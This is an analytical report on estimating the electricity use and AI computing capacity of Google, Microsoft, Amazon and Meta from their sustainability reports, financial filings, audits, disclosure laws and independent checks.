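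S&P Global has identified individual projects that make up about 35 GW (83%) of Amazon's nearly 42 GW renewable portfolio. Part of the gap arises because Amazon's total includes solar panels on its own buildings, while S&P Global counts only large projects. The gap is more serious for Microsoft, because about a quarter of its contracted capacity comes from a 10.5 GW agreement with Brookfield that S&P Global can't break down by technology. At the capacity factors used above, 10.5 GW would generate an average of 2.6 GW if it were all solar and 3.7 GW if it were all wind.

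Contracts can also shrink or disappear after a company announces them. Google warns that actual generation may differ from its contracted total because of project changes, terminations and performance. An outsider estimating future supply should therefore separate working plants from planned ones and check whether the planned ones have permits and a grid connection.

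## How old the figures are when they appear

When a company publishes its electricity use, some of the data can be two years old, while the figures in its quarterly accounts are only a few months old.

| Publication | Period covered | Published | Age of newest data | Age of oldest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's environmental report | January–December 2025 | June 30, 2026 | 6 months | 18 months |
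| Amazon's sustainability report | January–December 2025 | July 1, 2026 | 6 months | 18 months |
| Microsoft's data fact sheet | July 2024–June 2025 | July 9, 2026 | 12 months | 24 months |
| Meta's sustainability report | January–December 2025 | November 19, 2026 | 11 months | 23 months |
| Alphabet's quarterly accounts | July–September 2026 | October 28, 2026 | 1 month | 4 months |

The year in a report's title can mislead readers about the period it covers. Google, Microsoft and Meta name their reports after the year of publication, while Amazon uses the year the data cover. Google's 2026 report and Amazon's 2025 report therefore describe the same twelve months. Google also includes some achievements from the first half of 2026, so a project in its report may be newer than the electricity figures.

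Meta has been publishing its sustainability report later each year. It dates the latest one November 19, 2026, 323 days after the end of the year it covers. The previous two came out on September 12, 2025 (Meta, 2025) and August 28, 2024 (Meta, 2024), 255 and 241 days after year-end. Meta's electricity use is growing 35% a year, so a delay 82 days longer than in 2024 puts the published figure about 7% further behind Meta's actual use at the time of publication.

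### Deadlines for financial filings

Financial accounts appear much sooner because the SEC sets deadlines. The federal rule *§ 249.308a Form 10-Q* (eCFR) gives large companies 40 days after the end of a quarter to file a 10-Q. According to the accounting firm PwC, they have 60 days after the end of the year to file a 10-K and generally four business days to report a major event on Form 8-K. A contract for one data center is usually too small a part of these companies' business to require an 8-K, so the four-day deadline does little to help track individual sites.

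Microsoft's 10-K for the year to June 2026 was due by the end of August 2026. If the company keeps to its current timetable, it will publish its electricity use for the same twelve months in July 2027, at least ten months after that deadline.

Spending figures could appear later if companies switched to the half-yearly reporting that the SEC (2026) has proposed. If the deadline stayed at 40 days, a company with a December year-end could wait until August instead of May to report its January spending. Companies could still choose to publish quarterly results.

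### Correcting for growth

When electricity use grows steadily, the average for a year is close to the rate in the middle of that year. Google's average of 4.8 GW for 2025 therefore describes early July 2025, almost exactly a year before the company published it. An outsider can bring the figure up to date with a simple formula:

current draw = reported average × (1 + annual growth)^(years since the middle of the period)

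If their power use kept growing at 38% a year, Google's data centers were drawing about 6.7 GW on the day the report came out. The table gives the same estimate for the other companies that publish a total. It also gives an estimate for each company on the day before its next report, assuming that report comes out on the same date in 2027.

| Company | Reported average (GW) | Annual growth | On publication day (GW) | Day before the next report (GW) |
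|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (data centers) | 4.8 | 38% | 6.7 (38% higher) | 9.2 (90% higher) |
| Microsoft | 4.2 | 24% | 5.9 (39% higher) | 7.3 (72% higher) |
| Meta | 2.8 | 35% | 4.3 (51% higher) | 5.8 (104% higher) |

Microsoft's electricity use is growing more slowly than Google's, but its figures are half a year older when published, so they need about the same correction to estimate use on that day. Just before Meta publishes its next report, it could be using twice as much power as the average given in its previous one.

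The formula can also estimate the companies' figures for the same date. For early December 2026, it gives about 7.7 GW for Google's data centers, 6.4 GW for Microsoft's and 4.4 GW for Meta's.

The method can be tested on past figures. Microsoft's electricity use grew 27% in fiscal 2024. Assuming the same growth in fiscal 2025 gives 37.8 TWh, 2% above the actual total. For 2025, the method gives totals about 8% too low for Google and 11% too low for Meta, because growth sped up at both companies.

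These errors are much smaller than those from ignoring growth. Using the previous year's total unchanged would have given an estimate 19% too low for Microsoft and more than 25% too low for Google and Meta.

The correction becomes less reliable as the figures age. If growth in Google's electricity use slowed to its 2024 rate of 27%, the company's draw just before the next report would be 7.8 GW, compared with 10.9 GW if growth rose to 50%. Alphabet's capital expenditure more than doubled in the year to September 2026, so a return to 27% looks unlikely.

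### Microsoft's Atlanta data center

It is reasonable to assume steady growth for a whole company, but not for a single city, where one new campus can add hundreds of megawatts within months. Microsoft's location table lists 11,718 MWh for Atlanta in the year to June 2025, an average draw of 1.3 MW. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports that its new AI data center there began operating in October 2025, at least three months after that year ended.

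Microsoft's announcement describes the site's chips and cooling but doesn't give its power capacity. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates it from satellite and drone images, the cooling equipment and company disclosures:

| Date | Progress | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2023 | Land clearing begins | – | – |
| October 14, 2025 | Two buildings operating | 321 MW | 388,000 |
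| June 14, 2026 | Four buildings operating | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The first two buildings, at 321 MW, could use 11,718 MWh in about a day and a half. All four buildings were running by the time Microsoft published the location table in July 2026. Anyone who took the table's Atlanta line as current would have concluded that Microsoft had almost no computing there.

Epoch AI's power estimates are uncertain. It warns that a site's actual cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its model's estimate. In the few cases where it had other evidence to compare, the difference was a factor of 1.5 or less. Even half of 636 MW would be more than 200 times the average in Microsoft's table.

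The next report will still understate the site because Microsoft's fiscal 2026 includes only about eight months of the first two buildings and just over two weeks of the other two. If the computing equipment ran at full power whenever it was available, it would average 243 MW over the year, or 38% of the capacity installed by year-end. That partial year should be in the figures Microsoft publishes in July 2027. The first full year for all four buildings runs from July 2026 to June 2027, and on the current timetable Microsoft will publish it in July 2028, 33 months after the site opened.

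Even then, the campus may not have its own line, because the location table covers only data centers that Microsoft owns. According to Epoch, the developer QTS built the campus and Microsoft is the tenant. The 1.3 MW therefore presumably comes from another site in the area. Fairwater's electricity should be included in Microsoft's company-wide total, which covers leased sites.

Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers need 20% to 50% more power than their computing equipment alone, which means roughly 760 to 950 MW for the Atlanta campus. Running at that level for a full year would use 6.7 to 8.4 TWh, or 18% to 23% of the electricity Microsoft used in fiscal 2025. Actual use will be lower because the chips won't run at full power all the time.

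### How far spending runs ahead of operation

The large AI data centers that Epoch tracks take just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Atlanta's first two buildings took 30 months from the start of land clearing. But companies spend most of the money long after work on the site begins, because the chips cost more than the building and arrive last.

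Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of this, $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to buildings, power equipment, labor and land. When Epoch has no better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior and install the servers and network.

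Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of the average gap between payment and operation. Suppose a company pays for the hardware evenly over the last five months, and for everything else evenly over a 30-month construction period:

- Hardware is 68% of the cost, and the company pays for it 2.5 months before operation on average.
- Everything else is 32% of the cost, and the company pays for it 15 months before operation on average.
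- The weighted average is 0.68 × 2.5 + 0.32 × 15 = 6.5 months.

For construction times of 1 to 3.6 years, the average gap ranges from about four to nine months, which supports the six-month delay assumed earlier for Google's cost per gigawatt. The main weakness is that the timing of hardware payments is uncertain, since a company may pay suppliers months before delivery or well after it.

If computers start running an average of 6.5 months after Alphabet pays for them, those it paid for in mid-August 2025 would have started around the end of February 2026. Alphabet's accounts published in October 2025 included that spending. The computers' electricity use will first be counted in Google's total for 2026, due around the end of June 2027. Outsiders could therefore have seen a sign of the computers in the accounts about 20 months before the electricity figures are due.

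The gap between spending and operation is shorter when another firm pays for the building. If QTS financed the construction in Atlanta, Microsoft would have spent most of its own cash there on hardware in the last few months before the site started running, even though land clearing began in 2023. Its spending would then precede operation by only two or three months on average.

### Delays in power supply

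How much a late grid connection lengthens the gap depends on when the company learns of the delay. If power arrives a year late and the chips are already on site, everything the company has paid for sits unused for another twelve months. The average gap then grows from 6.5 to 18.5 months, or to about 21 months with the slowest construction time. If the company foresees the delay and postpones the chips, only the building sits unused for the extra year, and the average gap is about 10 months.

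The one-year delay is only an example, but the companies have trouble getting power on time. Harder reports that Meta may turn to natural gas when utilities can't deliver electricity fast enough. Epoch allows for such delays in its dates. If a building still lacks cooling or power equipment 150 days after its roof is complete, Epoch waits for evidence of both before counting the building as operational.

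Epoch notes that some companies call a site "operational" from the date it starts drawing power, while others use the date its computing clusters come online. Two sites with the same announced opening date could therefore be at different stages. Under either definition, a site may also open before all of it is running. Fairwater Atlanta, for example, opened in October 2025 with about half of its current capacity.

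Power contracts can look much further into the future than spending figures do. *Tech giants including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft acknowledge AI's strain* describes Meta's investments in projects that could support up to 6.6 GW of clean energy by 2035. That total includes existing plants, so some of the power may be available immediately, while the rest is up to a decade away.

Harder reports that Meta has contracted more than 30 GW of clean energy in all, less than half of which is generating electricity so far. Microsoft's proportion is similar. Google compares the 12 GW it contracted in 2025 with the needs of a country the size of Greece, but qualifies the comparison with "once operational".

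Clancy reports that Meta's executives blame stalled clean-energy projects on long queues for grid connections and permits. A stalled solar farm doesn't necessarily delay a data center, because the data center can use ordinary grid power or gas in the meantime. Meta's electricity use grew faster in 2025 than in 2024 despite those queues.

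## Who checks the figures and what the law requires

Outside accountants audit what the four companies spend each year but review their electricity and emissions totals less thoroughly. They don't check some of the most detailed figures at all, including Microsoft's table of electricity use by location. An executive can go to prison for certifying false accounts, but no US law requires any of the four companies to publish its total electricity use.

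### What an audit confirms

The annual accounts in a 10-K get the strictest check. The auditor compares samples of transactions with invoices and contracts, tests the company's internal controls, and gives an opinion on whether the statements are free of material error. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify every 10-K and 10-Q. An officer who willfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

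An audit provides good evidence of how much a company spent on AI chips, but little evidence of how many it bought or how it uses them. Suppose a company records $1 billion of new AI chips. The auditor can establish that the company bought them, owes or has paid that amount, and recorded the purchase in the right year. The accounts would look the same whether the company bought 25,000 chips at $40,000 each or 40,000 at $25,000. The auditor also doesn't need to find out whether the chips train language models or choose advertisements. The date the chips enter service matters to the auditor because depreciation starts then, but the accounts don't give that date for individual sites.

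The audit covers the notes to the annual accounts, including those on leases and purchase commitments, so it covered Microsoft's $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet started at the end of June 2026. The September figures for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta come from 10-Qs, which accountants only review. Statements on earnings calls are neither audited nor reviewed. These include Alphabet's 60/40 split between servers and other spending, which several estimates of its computing rely on.

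US law also gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts if they label them as forecasts and warn that results may differ. Microsoft and Amazon both invoke this protection in their sustainability publications. It doesn't cover figures for past electricity use, and a company that deliberately misled investors about those could still face a fraud claim. Executives must personally certify the company's financial accounts, but not its electricity figures.

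### What the accountants did for electricity and emissions

Ernst & Young reviews selected environmental figures for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and Deloitte & Touche reviews Microsoft's. The same two firms audit these companies' accounts. All the environmental reviews follow the same American standards for limited assurance.

To check Google's figures, Ernst & Young mainly questioned the people responsible, studied the systems that produce the data and applied analytical procedures, which involve looking for inconsistent numbers. For example, if the number of servers doubled but electricity use rose by only 10%, the accountant would ask why.

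Deloitte describes its work for Microsoft in more detail. For a selection of figures, it tested the arithmetic, compared the figures with underlying records or observed how Microsoft collected the data. The extra detail doesn't prove that Deloitte checked more than Ernst & Young, because Ernst & Young also mentions "such other procedures" in its letters without listing them.

A review of this kind can easily miss an omission. Suppose Google left out a leased data center that drew a steady 20 MW. The site would use 175,000 MWh a year, only 0.4% of Google's total and too little to stand out in a comparison with the previous year. Checking a sample of listed sites against their electricity bills wouldn't reveal the omission either, because the missing site wouldn't be on the list.

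The accountants would also ignore an error they considered immaterial, and none of the letters gives a threshold. If the threshold were 5%, a common rule of thumb, Google's total could be off by up to 2.2 TWh, or about 250 MW of average draw.

Deloitte adds that collecting enough evidence to support its conclusion does not reduce the uncertainty inherent in the figures. If Microsoft estimates a site's electricity use from its capacity, an accountant can confirm that the company applied the method correctly, but the result is still an estimate.

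### Which figures the reviews cover

| Figure | Outside check |
|---|---|
| Google's total electricity and its use by world region, 2025 | Limited assurance |
| Google's water use by data-center location, 2025 | Limited assurance |
| Microsoft's total electricity, fiscal 2025 | Limited assurance |
| Microsoft's electricity by world region and by location | None |
| Meta's total electricity, 2024 | Limited assurance |
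| Amazon's market-based Scope 2 emissions, 2025 | Limited assurance |
| Amazon's percentage of renewable electricity, 2025 | Limited assurance |

Microsoft's regional figures are more reliable than they appear in the table. They add up exactly to the total that Deloitte reviewed, so an error in one region would have to be offset by errors in others. The figures in the location table can't be checked this way, because Microsoft doesn't publish a separate reviewed total for the data centers it owns.

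Deloitte reviewed each earlier year's figures when they first came out, but it did not review Microsoft's later revisions to them. This makes growth rates less certain. Calculating growth from the newest edition avoids mixing methods, but it compares a reviewed figure for fiscal 2025 with a revised, unreviewed one for fiscal 2024. If the fiscal 2024 total were off by up to 2% in either direction, Microsoft's growth would be between 22% and 27% instead of 24%.

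Ernst & Young reviewed Meta's electricity total for 2024, which was 66,325,077 gigajoules. At 3.6 gigajoules per MWh, that is 18,423,632 MWh, within 2 MWh of the total in Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025). The index's electricity figures for individual data centers are weaker evidence, because Meta claims limited assurance only on "select" metrics in the index, and the schedule that Ernst & Young reviewed gives electricity for the company as a whole.

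Amazon does not publish its total electricity consumption, but Ernst & Young reviewed its claim to have matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy. Calculating that percentage requires a company-wide total in megawatt-hours, so Amazon must already have the figure and could publish it without measuring anything new.

Amazon's method for estimating missing consumption data also looks better suited to AI data centers than Google's, which relies on floor area. When Amazon lacks a data center's actual consumption, it bases its estimate on similar operations and adjusts for differences in equipment efficiency.

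The best estimate of Amazon's electricity use relies on its location-based emissions. Because these appear only in a footnote to the schedule that Ernst & Young reviewed, it is unclear how closely the accountants looked at them. The water figures behind the competing estimate have weaker support, because none of the five assurance statements linked in Amazon's report is for water.

A company can revise a figure after it has been verified. Amazon raised its figure for 2024 capital goods emissions after Apex, an environmental services company, had verified it. A verifier checks a figure against the company's chosen method, and the company can later improve that method or its data, so the revision doesn't mean Apex made a mistake.

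### The US federal climate rule

In March 2024 the SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule that would have required larger listed companies to report Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in securities filings if they were material to investors. Outside assurance would have been phased in later. The SEC put the rule on hold before it took effect, while opponents challenged it in court. 3BL Media's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules* reports that by June 2026 the SEC had proposed scrapping it. The public had 60 days to comment, according to 3BL Media's *The SEC Steps Back From Climate Rules*.

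State financial officers welcomed the proposal, which could save companies an estimated $7.9 billion, according to West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*. Public pension managers opposed it, arguing that investors can't always get climate information elsewhere, Chemnick (2026) reports in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*. The reversal could also end up in court because investor advocates question whether it is legal, according to Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit*.

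Losing the rule matters less for estimates of AI computing than the dispute suggests, because the rule covered emissions rather than megawatt-hours and required no disclosures about individual data centers. Its main benefit would have been stronger checking and clearer legal liability for numbers that these companies mostly publish anyway.

### California's SB 253

California's SB 253 goes further. It applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue, which includes all four. Its implementing regulation took effect on October 12, 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026), and the first reports on Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions were due on November 10.

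Business groups had sued, arguing among other things that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. A federal appeals court ruled the day before the deadline. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court refused to block the Scope 1 and Scope 2 requirements but found that the Scope 3 requirement, planned for 2027, probably violates the First Amendment. The court reached the same conclusion about SB 261, a companion law on climate-related financial risk. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) stresses that the decision did not change the November deadline.

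SB 253 reports are supposed to be public. The maximum penalty is $500,000 a year, about what Alphabet's capital expenditure came to every 77 seconds in the September quarter. California's regulator also said in advance that it would not punish incomplete first reports from companies that had made a good-faith effort. For companies this large, the damage to their reputation from ignoring the law is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

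The filings add little for Google, Microsoft and Meta, which already publish more, but they could be more useful for Amazon. SB 253 requires companies to follow the GHG Protocol, which generally calls for both location-based and market-based Scope 2 totals. Amazon's location-based figure should therefore appear in a public filing every year instead of depending on a footnote. Converting that figure into electricity use would still require an assumption about the grid's carbon intensity.

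Unless a narrower duty applies, the ruling on Scope 3 also lets companies in the US choose whether to report emissions from making servers or from rented computing that the provider operates.

### Europe's rules on data centers and company reports

The EU already collects the kind of figures that would help most. A 2024 regulation requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report each site's electricity use, water use and other measures to a European database every year. The rule covers sites far smaller than a typical AI data center, but exempts those used only for defense or civil protection.

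The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU, because the regulation treats figures for individual data centers as confidential. The underlying directive also requires operators to publish information themselves, except for trade secrets. An official could therefore look up the electricity use of one of Google's European sites, while outsiders have only Google's single figure for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Each member state sets its own penalties.

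A separate EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, requires companies to publish emissions, energy use and other sustainability information. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to narrow it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual revenue. Member states set the penalties for this law too.

These cuts exclude many smaller companies, but the four's large European subsidiaries could still have to report. Companies report energy use in megawatt-hours under the directive's standards, so the subsidiaries' reports may eventually include an energy figure for part of Amazon's operations. Reports from non-European parent companies are due later, under separate standards. Neither set of reports would necessarily separate data centers from warehouses, or one site from another.

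### Surveys and bills on individual data centers

The US government's pilot surveys of data centers are voluntary, so a company faces no penalty for declining. If a national survey were compulsory, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) could seek civil fines from companies that refused to answer. How much it published about individual data centers would depend on the survey's design. EIA publishes the output of named power plants, but its surveys of energy use in commercial buildings produce statistics that don't identify individual buildings.

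Several proposals would require more disclosure. One of them, the Clean Cloud Act, which Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman introduced in 2025, would have federal agencies collect annual electricity data from large data centers and charge them fees when their power exceeds an emissions limit. The bill has not become law.

California legislators passed a bill in 2025 that would have required data centers to report their water use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules before understanding their effect on businesses and customers. A Texas law from the same year requires large new electricity users to, among other things, tell the utility about duplicate connection requests elsewhere in the state. This helps the utility avoid counting one project twice, but it doesn't give the public a list of data centers and their electricity demand.

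The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who must report | What they report | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC climate rule | Nobody, since it never took effect | Material Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Nothing | None |
| California's SB 253 | Companies with revenue above $1 billion that do business there | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Company totals | Up to $500,000 a year |
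| EU data-center scheme | Operators of sites with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Electricity, water and other measures for each site | Country and EU totals | Set by member states |
| EU company reporting | Companies above 1,000 employees and €450 million in revenue | Emissions, energy use and other topics | Company reports | Set by member states |
| EIA pilots | Nobody, since they are voluntary | Energy use of data centers | Statistics | None |

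### The case for publishing figures for each site

Supporters of mandatory disclosure point out that a data center can burden people outside the company that runs it. A utility may build power plants for the data center and recover part of the expense from other customers if it uses less power than expected. Residents may share its water supply or live near its generators. They can't judge these effects from a company-wide total, because the effects depend on the site.

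Senator Ron Wyden told Meta, in a letter his office published, that large data centers can consume up to 5 million gallons of water a day, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people. That upper figure is realistic, given that Google's site in Council Bluffs consumed an average of 3.7 million gallons a day in 2025.

Wyden asked for answers by May 29, 2026. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee published the letter about Meta's gas-powered projects in Ohio and Texas, in which senators gave the company until March 27 to explain its reliance on gas and hand over documents. Such letters put pressure on a company, but Congress generally needs a subpoena to compel an answer, and the public sees the reply only if someone releases it.

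Disclosing past electricity use would also cost companies little, because they already have bills or meter readings for most large sites. Power-plant owners still compete even though EIA publishes their plants' output.

### The case for confidentiality

The companies' best argument against disclosing planned loads is that competitors could use them to estimate how much computing a company was about to have, as they could with Meta's campus in Louisiana. Landowners and equipment suppliers could also raise their prices once they knew how much a company needed.

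This argument is much stronger for future capacity than for past consumption. By the time Microsoft published its location table, the newest data were a year old. For years, Meta has listed the electricity use of each data center it owns, which suggests that the commercial harm is tolerable.

In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to keep *The Oregonian* from obtaining records of Google's water use, which the city said were a trade secret. The city gave up the case in December 2022 and released the figures, which showed that Google had used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. Google now publishes the site's water use every year, and reported 654 million gallons for 2025. It has kept expanding its data centers since the disclosure.

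Security is a weaker reason to hide annual totals. An attacker can already find most large data centers on a map, and knowing that a site averaged 355 MW last year would help little more. Secrecy is easier to justify for the layout of substations, backup systems and network connections. Secrecy could also matter for sites that serve the military or intelligence agencies, but a law could exempt them, as the EU's does.

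Companies now have a constitutional argument as well. The court blocked California's Scope 3 requirement, which involves estimates about suppliers and customers, but let the requirements on a company's own emissions and purchased energy proceed. A rule requiring companies to report metered electricity at their own sites seems closer to the part that survived. But this was an early ruling on which side would probably win, and the case isn't over. *What's next for California's climate laws following an appeals court split decision* (Mirza, 2026) describes the laws' remaining path. Ceres, a group that works with investors on climate issues, reaffirmed its support for the laws after the ruling.

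Delaying publication would address many of the objections on both sides. If companies published each site's electricity use a year after the fact, residents and researchers could check past claims, and competitors would learn little about the newest chips.

### What shareholders have asked for

Some of Meta's shareholders have tried to get more information through resolutions. *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, from a database run by the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), asks Meta to explain how it will meet its climate commitments as AI increases its energy demand. Another resolution in the database criticizes Meta for relying on energy certificates, which generally don't lead to new renewable power plants.

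The first resolution excludes proprietary information, so Meta could comply without revealing the load of any site. The resolution's supporters mainly want to know whether Meta's climate plans are credible. They now have stronger grounds for concern, as Harder reports that Meta's emissions rose by 45% in 2025, and Clancy reports that AI growth has outpaced the assumptions behind the company's pledges.

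Investors also have a financial reason to ask, because local opposition could delay projects, according to the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR, 2026). In El Paso, for example, the city council intervened in a regulatory case over gas plants for Meta's data center.

PRI lists the first resolution as filed, without a vote count. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes, so if he opposed a resolution and half of the other votes supported it, the official result would be only about 20%. Alphabet's founders also hold just over half of its votes. A low result at either company can hide substantial support among outside shareholders. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder, so their results are easier to interpret.

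Even a majority vote for a shareholder proposal wouldn't force a company to publish anything, because such proposals aren't legally binding. They work by putting pressure on management, as Attanayake (2026) explains in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*. The SEC's planned changes would weaken that pressure. Webb and Gambetta (2026) write in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* that lawsuits could pause the changes, and that some market participants fear states will compete to offer companies the weakest rules.

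### What outsiders can check for themselves

The best independent evidence comes from records that another party keeps for its own reasons, such as a supplier's accounts. Nebius's announcement of its deal with Meta corroborates the value of the conditional commitment in Meta's filing, but not the number of chips it will pay for.

Such matches are rare. Nvidia discloses how much of its revenue comes from its largest direct customers but doesn't name them. Some of those customers are manufacturers that assemble servers for other companies, so outsiders can't simply compare Nvidia's sales to Microsoft with Microsoft's purchases.

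Project lists are another way to check a company's claims. S&P Global has traced most of Amazon's renewable portfolio to specific projects, which is good evidence that most of it is real.

Official electricity statistics allow a rougher check. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found from meter data that data centers there used about 7.0 TWh in 2024. Microsoft's figure for Dublin, 1.3 TWh in the year to June 2025, would be 19% of that. This share is plausible for a large cloud company, but the comparison would expose only a gross overstatement. If Microsoft had left out a whole building, the share could still look plausible.

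Permits for backup generators give more local detail. Suppose a permit allows 50 diesel generators of 3 MW each, or 150 MW in total. If one in five is a spare, the rest could support a load of about 120 MW. If the company reported an average draw of 200 MW there, it would need to explain the difference, unless another permit covered part of the site. The permit would do little to confirm or refute a reported draw of 60 MW, because the buildings might be half empty. This method can also underestimate the load at AI sites, since an operator may decide that some training work doesn't need backup power.

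Satellite and aircraft images can show whether equipment is running. In 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at xAI's data center were operating. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, then released thermal images from a flight over the site that showed heat coming from 33 turbines. The images couldn't show how many chips the turbines were powering.

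In 2022 the Dutch newspaper *Noordhollands Dagblad* reported that Microsoft's data centers in Hollands Kroon had used 84 million liters of drinking water in 2021, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million. Microsoft now lists 46 million liters for the same area in fiscal 2025, still more than twice the highest of those estimates.

These checks work best on a single contract, building or power plant. An outsider testing Google's total of 43.6 TWh this way would need the electricity bills for its sites worldwide, including leased sites where the landlord holds the account. Utilities normally keep customers' bills private, so the accountants' limited review is still the strongest check available on company-wide electricity use.

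## Turning the figures into an estimate of AI computing

The electricity tables that Google, Microsoft and Meta publish do not list AI separately. Google's data centers used 27% more electricity in 2024, an increase that *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) attributes to all of the company's products together, including AI. Converting Google's 4.8 GW into a number of AI chips therefore requires an estimate of AI's share.

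As with Meta's spending, that share depends on what counts as AI. Google Search, for instance, now shows AI summaries next to its ordinary results. The simplest rule is to count everything that runs on specialised AI chips, whatever the product.

The electricity figures don't separate training from everyday use either. Alphabet's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing served Google Cloud in 2025, but that split is by customer, and either half can include both training and everyday use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the statement to estimate that 46% went to Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, with a 90% interval from 32% to 67%. Epoch acknowledges "significant guesswork" in the estimate. The evidence is better for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, reported figures suggest that OpenAI used about half of its computing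 in 2025 for research and training and about half for serving users.

### What the partial disclosures can support

Google has published one detailed measurement of electricity use by AI. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips used 58% of this, and the processors and memory of their host servers used 25%. Most of the rest went to idle machines kept in reserve and to cooling and other overhead.

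A billion prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each would use 240 MWh a day, an average draw of 10 MW. Ten billion a day would need 100 MW, about 2% of what Google's data centers draw. But the 0.24 watt-hour figure excludes training, video generation and the computing that Google rents to other companies, so the 2% is not an estimate of AI's share of Google's electricity use.

Multiplying a median by the number of prompts also gives the wrong total. Suppose five prompts use 0.1, 0.2, 0.24, 0.5 and 10 watt-hours. The median is 0.24, but the average is 2.2, because one long task uses far more than the others combined.

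The result also depends on what the measurement includes. Using a narrower method, closer to that of earlier studies, Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 watt-hours for the same median prompt. The figure quickly goes out of date. It fell 33-fold in a year, and Google warns in *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* that it will change with new models and with the way people use them.

Amazon said it added more than 1.2 GW of data-center capacity in the last quarter of 2025, a figure that ESG Dive also reports and that includes ordinary cloud servers as well as AI. Amazon also disclosed that it had 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips in place by early February 2026, which Epoch AI estimates would draw about 1.2 GW with their servers. The quarter's new capacity could therefore have powered nearly all of these chips, but Epoch thinks Amazon had received about half of them before July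 2025. Much of the new capacity must have gone to other equipment or still been waiting for chips. The 1.2 GW is a rough ceiling on the AI capacity in Amazon's new buildings that quarter, but it doesn't show how much of the new capacity was used for AI.

### The formula and its range

With an assumed AI share, the conversion takes one line:

chips = average draw × AI share ÷ (PUE × power per chip)

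The power per chip has to include the chip's share of the power used by other server parts, such as the host processor, memory and fans. Google's average draw in 2025 was 4.84 GW before rounding, and its PUE is 1.09. The other two inputs, an AI share of 30% to 60% and 1.0 to 1.5 kW per chip, are assumptions.

- 4.84 GW ÷ 1.09 = 4.44 GW for all computing equipment
- Low estimate: 4.44 GW × 30% ÷ 1.5 kW = 0.9 million chips
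- High estimate: 4.44 GW × 60% ÷ 1.0 kW = 2.7 million chips

The midpoints, 45% and 1.25 kW, give 1.6 million. Changing one input at a time shows where the uncertainty comes from:

| Input changed | Range | Chips (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| AI share | 30% to 60% | 1.1–2.1 |
| Power per chip | 1.0 to 1.5 kW | 1.3–2.0 |
| Electricity total | 5% either way | 1.5–1.7 |
| PUE | 1.05 to 1.15 | 1.5–1.7 |

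On these assumptions, the AI share affects the estimate most, and a closer audit of the electricity total would hardly narrow the range. The estimate describes the middle of 2025, so it needs the correction for growth before comparison with a later count.

### Measured power per chip

*Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the average power Google measured for five types of TPU server across its data centers. Dividing each server's power by its number of chips gives between 0.15 and 0.54 kW per chip, far below 1.0 kW.

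Their study predates Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, so the estimate for Ironwood relies on rated power. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full Ironwood system has 1.8 times the rated power of a TPU v5p system, with nearly the same number of chips. If actual power rose in proportion, an Ironwood chip and its share of the server together draw about 1.0 kW.

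For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from the rated power of common servers and adds 14% for other computing equipment. The last column of the table gives the number of chips Google would have if its AI computing drew 2.0 GW (45% of 4.44 GW) and consisted entirely of one type:

| Chip | Power per chip with server (kW) | Basis | Chips in 2.0 GW (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 0.15 | Measured average | 13.7 |
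| TPU v6e | 0.27 | Measured average | 7.4 |
| TPU v5p | 0.54 | Measured average | 3.7 |
| Ironwood | about 1.0 | Scaled from v5p | about 2 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1.45 | Rated maximum | 1.4 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.09 | Rated maximum | 1.0 |

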